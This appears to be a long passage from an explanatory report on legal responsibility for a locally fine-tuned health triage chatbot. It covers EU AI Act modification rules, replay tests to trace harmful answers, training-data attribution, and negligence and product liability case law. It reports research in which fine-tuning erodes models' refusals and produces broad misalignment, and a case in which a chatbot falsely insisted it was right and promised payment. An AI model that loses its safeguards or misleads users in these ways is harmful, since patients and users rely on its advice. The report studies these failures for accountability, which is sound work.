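The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of compute. They cover products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices, and AI components that keep such products safe. They also cover listed uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Triaging patients in emergency healthcare is one of the listed uses. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, arrange human oversight and make it accurate and robust. A health service could hardly meet these duties without testing how its chatbot handles emergencies.

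Under Article 25, a party other than the original provider takes over these duties in any of three situations:

| What the party does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A district buys an approved triage chatbot and renames it |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk | A hospital retrains that chatbot in a way its original assessment did not plan for |
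| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A company uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants |

The earlier provider then normally has to supply the information that the new one needs.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that sends job applicants' CVs to a hosted general-purpose system with a prompt it has written, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed any of the model's weights. The Act can therefore impose heavier duties on someone who writes a prompt than on someone who retrains a model on trillions of tokens.

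The clinic's case may not depend on Article 25, because the contractor started from a model, not a finished system. A health service that has a chatbot built and offers it to patients under its own name fits the Act's ordinary definition of a provider. The contractor would be the provider instead if it sold the chatbot to several districts under its own brand.

Either way, the chatbot has to be high-risk, and that depends on its intended purpose. The health service could call it a source of general health information, while patients use it to decide whether to go to hospital. Schnurr describes a similarly unclear case in which a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in the personnel department use it to compare candidates. He worries that a low threshold would make many ordinary users providers. For a health chatbot, too high a threshold seems worse, because a vague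 description of its purpose would leave patients using a chatbot that hadn't undergone the tests the law was meant to require. The Act also lets a provider classify a system in one of the eight areas as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must document its reasons, and the authorities can overrule it.

Once a system has passed its assessment, a change counts as a substantial modification if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Schnurr applies this definition to a retailer that bought software to screen applicants for junior jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos, the modification is very likely substantial. The answer is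 much less clear if the retailer retrains the software on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score takes seconds in the vendor's settings menu and changes no code or data, but it could change who gets an interview.

Schnurr proposes that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. He groups possible changes by where they occur, from the model's weights to system prompts, filters and human oversight. This approach is more useful for the clinic than a measure of compute, because removing the night nurse who reads along could matter more than another round of tuning. The project behind his paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules, but he alone is responsible for its conclusions. In June 2026 the Commission was still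 preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the Commission published its draft guidance on what counts as high-risk in the same week as the postponement.

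The start date for the clinic's duties depends on whether its chatbot is high-risk as an emergency triage system or as a medical device. A system lawfully in use before its start date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This gives a health service a reason to launch a chatbot early and then avoid changing it, even if retraining would make it safer. As adopted in 2024, the Act limited this advantage for systems meant for public authorities by requiring them to comply by 2 August 2030.

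The rules for medical devices may change again before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people as well as the Act does. It can then limit how several parts of the Act, including Article 25, apply to those products.

Patients have some protection during the delay, because the EU's medical device rules already apply. Under a provision much like Article 25, anyone who changes a device's purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. But the rules cover the chatbot only if it qualifies as a medical device, which again depends largely on what its maker claims it is for.

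### Approving changes in advance

If every round of retraining needed a new assessment, a health service would either stop updating its chatbot or update it without reporting the change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, handles this through predetermined change control plans. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued its guidance for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application.

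A plan for the clinic's chatbot might allow retraining every three months on new conversations from the same clinics. A new version could be released only if it referred at least 297 of 300 test emergencies to hospital and sent no more people with heartburn there than before. The plan would not cover replacing the underlying model or adding a second language. How much protection it gave would depend on the quality of its tests. For example, SafeTune's medical assistant would have qualified for release under a plan that tested only medical knowledge, even though it had lost many of its refusals.

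Article 43 of the AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider set out in advance and included in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in that assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas under the AI Act most providers in the eight listed areas assess their own systems. Schnurr points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that assesses its own system could be tempted to write a plan broad enough to cover almost any change.

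Even a carefully limited plan can miss a danger if it covers only one system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to score patients' risk before surgery, and a separate program on the ward uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The maker of the scoring software retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the ward program was tuned to the old scores, so it may now raise alarms less reliably even though nobody has changed it. The clinic would face the same problem if its chatbot passed urgency ratings to a booking system, so its plan should include a test of the two together.

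### American states and China

American state laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, mainly regulate the companies that train them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, but a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used that much compute itself or intends to. Someone who adds a small tuning run to another company's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the law, even if the run removes the model's safeguards. New York's RAISE Act also uses a very high compute threshold. The clinic's model was trained with about 1/140 of the compute in California's threshold, so these laws would not cover its original developer either.

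In China, whoever offers the service to the public is responsible, regardless of how much they tuned the model. Under the 2024 technical standard, companies building on someone else's model were to use only models that the authorities had already registered. An application that only calls a registered model can usually use a lighter local registration. A company that tunes the weights would normally have to file its own model and show that it passes the tests.

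This approach closes the gap that a compute threshold leaves, since even a tiny tuning run is not exempt. But the Chinese tests mostly concern forbidden content, so a health chatbot could pass them and still tell a patient with chest pain to wait until morning. The rules also give the state a say over the political content of every tuned model that the public uses, which is a serious drawback in a method of identifying who is responsible.

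### Proposals to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and the UK, consider whether governments should go further. A government could regulate modifiers directly, require original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, or combine these approaches.

Regulating modifiers directly would let an authority act against the party that made the dangerous change. It would also show well-meaning modifiers what the state expects of them, and even a simple duty to register would show regulators how many modifiers there are. The main objection is the number of modifiers. During 2023, Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000. Compliance would cost small companies proportionately more. Some would stay out of the market, and others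 would ignore the rules because they thought nobody would check. Modifiers may also lack the access or expertise to notice that they have damaged a safeguard.

Original developers are fewer and richer than the parties that tune their models, and many already monitor customers and restrict what they can tune. Making these practices compulsory would keep the number of regulated companies small. But if the restrictions covered only a developer's main business, the developer could have a subsidiary do the forbidden tuning. It might also ban modification altogether, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them. Many of these measures are impractical for an open-weight model such as the clinic's, so regulating original developers would do little for the clinic's patients.

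Governments can issue voluntary guidance quickly and use it to try out rules before making them compulsory. They could ask modifiers to update a model's documentation, report incidents and retest the model if they suspect that a change has increased risk, though many small modifiers would probably never read the guidance. Liability law covers harms that nobody predicted, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong.

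Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They would regulate modifiers directly only if evidence emerged that modified models cause harm. The rules would then cover only people who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to believe the result could be unacceptably dangerous. These modifiers would have to register and show either that their changes did not raise the risk too far or that they had dealt with that risk.

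This is a better target than compute alone, because it would catch someone who removes a powerful model's refusals using little compute. It works less well for accidents. A contractor that tests its tuned model, finds that it refuses less often and delivers it anyway has knowingly weakened a safeguard, but one that never tests can claim ignorance. The wider criterion, having reason to believe that the result is dangerous, would cover the second contractor only if regulators decided that tuning a model for patients is itself such a reason. If the law covered only the most powerful models, it would not apply to the clinic's small one, whatever the contractor knew.

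Waiting for evidence is also hard because few of the present rules would produce the records needed to link an injury to a modification. A modest remedy could be to require anyone who offers a tuned model to patients to keep the original weights, the tuned weights, a description of the training data and the test results for both versions. The contractor has all of these when it delivers the chatbot, but would find them much harder to reconstruct two years later, after a patient has been harmed.

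## How can anyone show which change caused a harmful answer?

Two years later, the patient who waited with chest pain may still want to know why the chatbot advised it. An investigator can run the same conversation many times, changing the weights, the system prompt or the retrieved documents one at a time, and compare how often the dangerous advice comes back. This requires someone to have kept the right records from the start, because the transcript alone can't show the cause.

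### Why one answer is not enough

The software picks words with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long series of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the words' probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, and the software chooses the word whose stretch contains the next number. If "wait" has a probability of 0.73 and "call" has 0.27, the number 0.70 gives "wait" and 0.75 gives "call". Since the model continues from the chosen word, one number can change the rest of the answer.

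Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw of each token, but answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

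The engineers traced the differences to how busy the server was. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many it handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total and change the choice between two nearly tied words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that at temperatures above zero, such differences hardly matter for words with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8. "Wait" and "call" both fall in that range, so the number of other patients writing that night could have affected the advice.

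Engineers can prevent this, but doing so slows the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab used routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. A health service that used such a method and logged the seed could reproduce the patient's answer word for word. This would be good evidence that the transcript was genuine and the records were complete. But it would not show which change was responsible, because the rerun would include all of them.

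### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A customer of a hosted model may be unable to rerun the version that gave a harmful answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI's service gives customers a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice when a model has changed under the same name. But the code does not give them access to the old version.

Hosts also retire models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with every version customers have tuned from them. It says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they would have to ask for it before they knew of any complaint.

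A provider may retire the original model before the versions tuned from it. In a schedule for its Azure cloud service, Microsoft listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 and 14 October 2027 for versions tuned from it. Microsoft says the service rejects every request to a retired model, so for a year a customer could run its tuned model there but not the original needed for comparison. Customers should therefore test both versions before launch and save the answers.

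### The records an investigation needs

| Record | Who holds it in the clinic's case | Who holds it for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the original model | Contractor, or anyone who saved the download | Host |
| Adapter or tuned weights | Contractor and health service | Host |
| Training conversations, tuning settings and seed | Contractor | Customer, and host in part |
| System prompt in use that night | Health service | Deployer; the host may have added its own |
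| Retrieved passages | Health service | Deployer |
| Generation settings, seed and software version | Health service | Deployer and host, each in part |
| Full conversation, with times | Health service, and perhaps the patient | Deployer, and perhaps the host |

Saving the exact text the model received for each answer also helps, because the software may have shortened the documents or the conversation to fit. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging this text along with any retries and filter decisions, because the final answer often doesn't show where a difference arose. For example, if a filter replaced the model's reply with a fixed message, testing the weights would be pointless.

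The holder should also record a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and give a copy of the hash to someone independent. Changing a file would change its hash, so nobody could quietly replace the tuned weights with a safer version after a complaint.

### A replay test of the chest-pain conversation

The figures in this test are invented. An investigator runs the original model and the tuned one 200 times each on the exact text from that night, with the same settings but a new seed for every run. Clinicians then mark the dangerous answers without knowing which model produced them.

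| Model | Dangerous answers in 200 runs | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Tuned | 30 | 15% | 10.7–20.6% |

The share of the tuned model's dangerous answers attributable to the tuning is the increase in the rate divided by the new rate:

share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (15 − 1) / 15 = 14/15 ≈ 93%

Here p₀ is the original model's rate and p₁ is the tuned model's. Suppose the same message arrived on 100 nights. The tuned model would give dangerous advice on about 15 of them, and the original on about one. Even if that one night were among the 15, the original would have answered safely on the other 14. If the measured rates are right, the probability that the patient would have received safe advice without the tuning is therefore at least 14 in 15, or about 93 per cent.

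The rates themselves are uncertain, mainly because the original gave only two dangerous answers. The ratio of the rates, R, is 15, and the share equals 1 − 1/R. The usual approximate interval for R uses its natural logarithm:

ln R ± 1.96 √(1/30 − 1/200 + 1/2 − 1/200) = 2.71 ± 1.42

This puts R between about 3.6 and 62, and the share between 72 and 98 per cent. More runs would be easy to do and would narrow the range. If the original gave 20 dangerous answers in 2,000 runs, the share would lie between 88 and 96 per cent. Very short tests are of little use. With 20 runs of each model, the most likely result is about three dangerous answers from the tuned model and none from the original, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 23 per cent of the time.

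In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that something was more likely than not (a probability above 50 per cent) a cause of the harm. The share exceeds 50 per cent when R is greater than 2, meaning the risk has more than doubled. Courts in England and the United States have sometimes used this doubled-risk test in cases about medicines and toxic substances, though judges disagree about when it is appropriate. The clinic's result meets the test even at the lower end of the interval. If the original had given 20 dangerous answers instead of two, R would be only 1.5 and the share a third. The replay alone would then not meet the standard, although the tuning would still have made the chatbot worse.

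In a replay, an investigator can give both models the exact message that the patient sent. This is an advantage over most medical evidence of this kind, because a drug study compares different people and a court has to assume that the claimant resembles them.

However, the result concerns only the advice. To link the advice to the injury, someone must still show that the patient would have gone to hospital if told to, and that treatment that night would have helped. The test also can't show that the contractor was careless, because it compares tuning with no tuning. To investigate that, the investigator could tune new versions on conversations that clinicians had reviewed, using several seeds because safety scores vary between otherwise identical tuning runs. If those versions gave the same advice just as often, careful work might not have prevented it.

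Conversations with several turns cause another difficulty. If the investigator keeps the chatbot's earlier replies, the original model has to continue from words that the tuned model wrote. If the investigator starts again from the first message, the original model may ask different questions, and the patient's recorded replies will no longer fit. It is probably best to run both tests and report both results.

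### When the prompt and the tuning act together

Suppose the health service's system prompt contained a line asking the chatbot to avoid unnecessary referrals at night. The investigator repeats the test without that line, again with invented results for 200 runs of each combination:

| Model | Dangerous answers without the line | Dangerous answers with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1%) |
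| Tuned | 4 (2%) | 30 (15%) |

Neither change alone raises the rate much, but together they raise it to 15 per cent. With the line in place, the share attributable to tuning is still 14/15, or 93 per cent. For the tuned model, the share attributable to the line is 13/15, or 87 per cent. The two shares add up to 180 per cent because most of the dangerous answers needed both changes, and both shares count those answers in full. The contractor could truthfully say that the advice would probably not have appeared without the health service's line, and the health service could say the same about the contractor's tuning.

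One way to divide the increase is to average each change's effect over the two possible orders. Adding the tuning first raises the rate by 1.5 points, and adding it second raises it by 14, for an average of 7.75. The same calculation gives 6.75 for the line, and the two averages add up to the full rise of 14.5 points from the untuned model without the line. But this is only a convention for dividing a joint effect, and a court might care more about which party could have foreseen the combination. The contractor would have seen about four dangerous answers in 200 if it had tested the chatbot without the health service's prompt, and the health service would have seen about two if it had tried its prompt on the original model.

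### Tracing the advice to training examples

The replay may show that tuning caused the advice without showing which of the 20,000 conversations were responsible. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. A common method calculates an influence score for example m:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

φ measures the behaviour, such as how probable the model makes the advice to wait, and ∇φ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it. Since training moves the weights against ∇ℓₘ, the gradient of the loss on the example, an example gets a high score if it pushes them towards the behaviour. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Computing it exactly is too expensive for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out and only compare directions.

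For example, suppose a model has two weights and ∇φ = (1, 2). Training on a conversation with gradient (−2, −1) pushes the weights along (2, 1). Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between (2, 1) and ∇φ is 0.8, so the conversation makes the dangerous advice more likely. A conversation with gradient (2, −1) has a similarity of 0 and should have almost no effect.

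Paulo and colleagues tested such scores on their model trained on bad career advice. They removed a fifth of the training examples, retrained the model and measured its misalignment again, with 12 training runs for each condition. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from about 45 to 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The scores also predicted misalignment across the middle of the ranking. Among models trained on separate tenths of the data, those trained on the more influential tenths were generally more misaligned.

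Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate. Influential examples tended to be moderately more overconfident and more clearly wrong, which is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's earlier finding that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Selecting examples by these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

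The training examples that cause a harmful answer may not be about what the patient asked. In one of the 44 test questions, someone who had felt heavy pressure in the chest for half an hour asked whether to get help or wait. The models were tuned on data about careers, but they generally gave their worst answers to the group of safety questions that included this one. An investigator who searched the clinic's data only for chest pain could therefore miss part of the cause.

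Influence scores also depend on the model. In the researchers' tests, filtering a model's training data usually worked less well with another model's scores than with its own. For career advice, the rankings from some pairs of models were negatively correlated. Rankings from the same model trained with different seeds agreed much better, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85. The investigator should therefore compute the scores on the clinic's own tuned weights rather than rely on a published list of dangerous examples.

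Attribution is better at finding conversations that may have caused a harmful answer than at proving that any one of them did. It estimates the effect of each example separately, so it can't show how examples act together. Removing the worst fifth of the career advice lowered misalignment by only about five points, because the remaining examples had much the same effect. If thousands of daytime replies had trained the clinic's chatbot to recommend the next available appointment, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. The investigator could rank the conversations, have clinicians read the top few hundred, and retrain without all the similar replies. If the rate of dangerous answers then fell much further than after removing the same number of replies at random, that would be good evidence that the group had contributed to those answers.

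### Who can run these tests

Seth and colleagues argue that whoever tuned a model is usually best placed to measure how its safety changed. In the clinic's case, that is the contractor, which also has the most to lose from the result. The health service has the prompt and the logs, and it too may be at fault. The patient has at most a copy of the conversation, and would need a court order to get the rest if the other parties did not cooperate.

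The health service could reduce this problem by requiring the contractor, in its contract, to hand over its records on delivery and deposit a copy with an independent body. If the contractor has deleted the training conversations to protect patients' privacy, nobody can do attribution or retraining, but the replay test needs only the weights and the records from that night. At two bytes per weight, the original model takes up about 16 gigabytes and an adapter adds little, so both would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

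## Who is liable when a locally tuned model's advice harms someone?

The patient who waited until morning could seek compensation through negligence, product liability or contract. A negligence claim requires proof that someone was careless, while for product liability it is enough that a product was defective. A contract claim requires that someone broke a promise to the patient, and patients of a public health service often have no contract with anyone involved. No court seems to have ruled yet on an injury caused by a locally tuned model, so lawyers have to work from statutes, rulings on other chatbots, and older cases about a newspaper column and a mushroom book.

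### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. The replay test helps mainly with proving causation.

The health service clearly owes its patients a duty of care. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury went to a London emergency department, where a receptionist told him he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within half an hour. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust responsible for the misleading information, although the receptionist had no medical training. A health service that uses a chatbot to answer patients at night would struggle to argue that it owes them a lesser duty.

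Whether the service took reasonable care depends partly on what a precaution would have cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in 1947. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of injury without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that 40 people a year describe a heart attack to the clinic's chatbot, and that tuning raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1 to 15 per cent, as in the invented replay test. That makes 5.6 extra dangerous answers a year. If one in ten leads to an injury costing €200,000, the expected loss is €112,000 a year. A test with 300 emergency messages might cost €5,000 of clinicians' time, so it would be careless to skip it. Courts rarely have figures this neat, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula.

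The contractor never met the patient, but a court would probably find that it too owed patients a duty, because it knew they would rely on the chatbot for health advice. It would have trouble claiming the danger was unforeseeable, because research on safety drift goes back to 2023. Its best argument may be that the health service added the line about avoiding unnecessary referrals at night without telling the contractor.

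A negligence claim against the original developer is much weaker, because the untuned model rarely gave dangerous advice in the replay. The patient would have to show that the developer knew of a specific danger, such as the model's tendency to omit emergency referrals after tuning, and failed to warn people who modify the model.

In California, none of these defendants could defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. They could still dispute the cause, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that someone else was at fault. The contractor, for example, could blame the health service's prompt.

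### When a company answers for its chatbot's words

Air Canada tried an argument of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline did not give this discount after travel. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

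The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. He received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a health service whose chatbot contradicts correct advice elsewhere on its website.

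A Munich court went further in May 2026, in a case about reputation. When a publisher's name was searched for with the German word for a scam, Google's AI Overview, a summary shown above the search results, began with "yes" and connected the publisher with unrelated companies that had bad reputations. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had answered in its own words and structure, and none of the linked pages made the connection it asserted (LG München I, 2026). Google could have found the error by comparing the summary with those pages, and the court held that readers' ability to check the links did not excuse the company.

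In an interim order, the court told Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google told Xpert.Digital that it intended to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). In a statement to The Decoder, the company maintained that the overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

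The Munich ruling helps an injured patient less than it may appear to. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop, but it does for compensation for carelessness. The court also relied on Google both offering the AI to users and controlling its algorithms. In the clinic's case, the health service offers the chatbot and the contractor shaped its weights, so the ruling doesn't settle which of them the chatbot's words should be attributed to.

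A Chinese court was more lenient toward the provider in January 2026. A user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot repeated that it was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and told the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the court held that a chatbot's promise does not bind its provider, because an AI system can't act as anyone's agent. The court also classed generative AI as a service, so strict product liability did not apply and the user had to show fault.

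Chinese courts apply a test of fault with three levels. They generally presume fault if a provider's system generates clearly illegal content. Providers must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings on subjects such as health. For accuracy, providers only have to take reasonable technical measures, judged by the risk and the state of the technology. A clinic that displayed a warning but never tested its chatbot on emergencies would meet the duty to warn and probably fail the duty to take reasonable measures.

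English law on false advice from chatbots is still uncertain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, drafted a statement on how existing principles, including negligent misstatement and professional negligence, apply. Consultation on the draft ended in February 2026, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

### Is advice a product?

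Product liability would spare the patient from proving carelessness, but courts have been reluctant to apply it to words. In 2016 an Austrian newspaper column recommended grated horseradish for pain. Courthouse News reported that the column told readers to leave the horseradish on their skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction and sued the publisher. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice is not a defective product. It reasoned that the advice was a service, unrelated to the paper it was printed on, and that the EU's product liability rules did not cover services.

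A US federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass. It added that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also be a product.

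That exception became important in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as missing safeguards for children, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the mother pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

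Under this distinction, the patient should describe the fault in the clinic's chatbot as one of design. Saying that the contractor supplied triage software that fails to recognise 15 per cent of emergencies sounds like a complaint about a faulty instrument, rather than about advice, as "the chatbot told me to wait" does. The replay test would support the claim about the software. The Munich judges' view could make this argument harder, because the more a court regards a chatbot's answers as its provider's own statements, the more they resemble a newspaper column.

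The new law supports both sides. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, even if customers only access it over a network. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. But according to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting it, information is not a product, including the content of digital files such as e-books. The directive does not specify which rule governs harmful information that software generates.

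The software rule seems to fit better. The chatbot's advice exists only because the software ran, whereas the columnist's mistake existed before anyone printed it, and the recitals say that software can cause damage through its execution. The Directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A triage chatbot that misses a heart attack seems closer to a smoke alarm that fails to sound than to a newspaper. Until the EU's top court rules on this, defendants will cite the horseradish case.

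### Who counts as the manufacturer in the EU

If the clinic is in an EU country and its chatbot goes into service in January 2027, the new rules apply. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, they cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules would still apply to an older chatbot, but a substantial modification after that date would probably bring it under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new.

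The health service could be a manufacturer even though it wrote no code. Under the Directive, manufacturers include anyone who has a product designed or manufactured, or who puts their own name on it. The product must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, but under the recitals this includes supplying free products and products made for a publicly funded service. The recitals seem to follow a 2001 ruling in which the EU court treated a Danish hospital as the producer of a fluid it had made to flush a donated kidney.

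The result would be different if the health service had only bought a finished chatbot under someone else's brand. *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note from the London barristers' chambers 2TG, describes an earlier EU case in which a heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The court treated the hospital as a service provider because the hospital had acquired the mattress from a supplier. A health service could therefore reduce its product liability by buying a chatbot under another company's brand, though it would still face negligence claims.

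The contractor could be a manufacturer in two ways, and its defence depends on which applies. It may have developed the chatbot as a product, using the downloaded model as a component. A manufacturer is liable for defective components it builds into its product, so proving that the fault was in the original weights would not help the contractor.

Alternatively, the contractor may count as someone who substantially modified an existing product outside its manufacturer's control. Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Turning a general model into a medical chatbot could easily do both. This test doesn't depend on training compute, so someone who used far less compute than the European Commission's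 one-third threshold could still be liable for an injury.

A modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect concerns a part of the product it didn't affect. For example, someone who replaces a car's engine isn't responsible for its faulty airbags. This defence works badly for a language model because, even if the modifier used an adapter and left the original weights untouched, every answer depends on both. A sensible court would compare how often the model gave the dangerous advice before and after tuning. If the rate was the same, the fault was probably in the original model, but if it rose from 1 to 15 per cent, the defence would fail.

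Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the contractor had not read it. Published studies of safety drift make this defence unlikely to succeed, even though nobody has yet measured how tuning affects emergency referrals.

### The open-source exclusion and hosted models

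The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university had released the clinic's model for research, the patient could not claim against the university under these rules. A commercial contractor that built the model into its chatbot would be liable for the model's faults as well as its own.

It is unclear which open-weight models count as open-source software and when a free release becomes commercial. The recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone can use, modify and redistribute, with openly shared source code. A model may not qualify if its licence forbids certain uses, or if its developer published the weights but not the training code. Supply in return for personal data counts as commercial unless the data are used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that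 gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service could also be acting commercially.

Even a commercial developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, or that the design of the finished chatbot caused the problem. The replay result would support both defences.

A company that hosts the model and sells tuning as a service is more exposed to liability. Under the Directive, a change remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it or can still supply updates. A host that checks a customer's training data, runs the training and keeps the weights seems to meet this description. If so, it could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release. The customer might still count as the manufacturer of the finished chatbot, but the patient could sue the host as well.

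The recitals suggest that the developer of an open-weight model does not authorise every change just because its licence expressly permits modification, at least where the change adds a component. Under them, merely making integration technically possible or not prohibiting it does not amount to consent. The opposite reading would make developers answerable for changes made by thousands of strangers.

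### Evidence and presumptions

The Directive helps a patient who has only the transcript. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the court can ask for the evidence in an understandable form. The court must protect trade secrets and keep the order proportionate.

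Several presumptions then help the claimant, and the defendant can try to rebut each of them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| It obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The product was defective |
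| It is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

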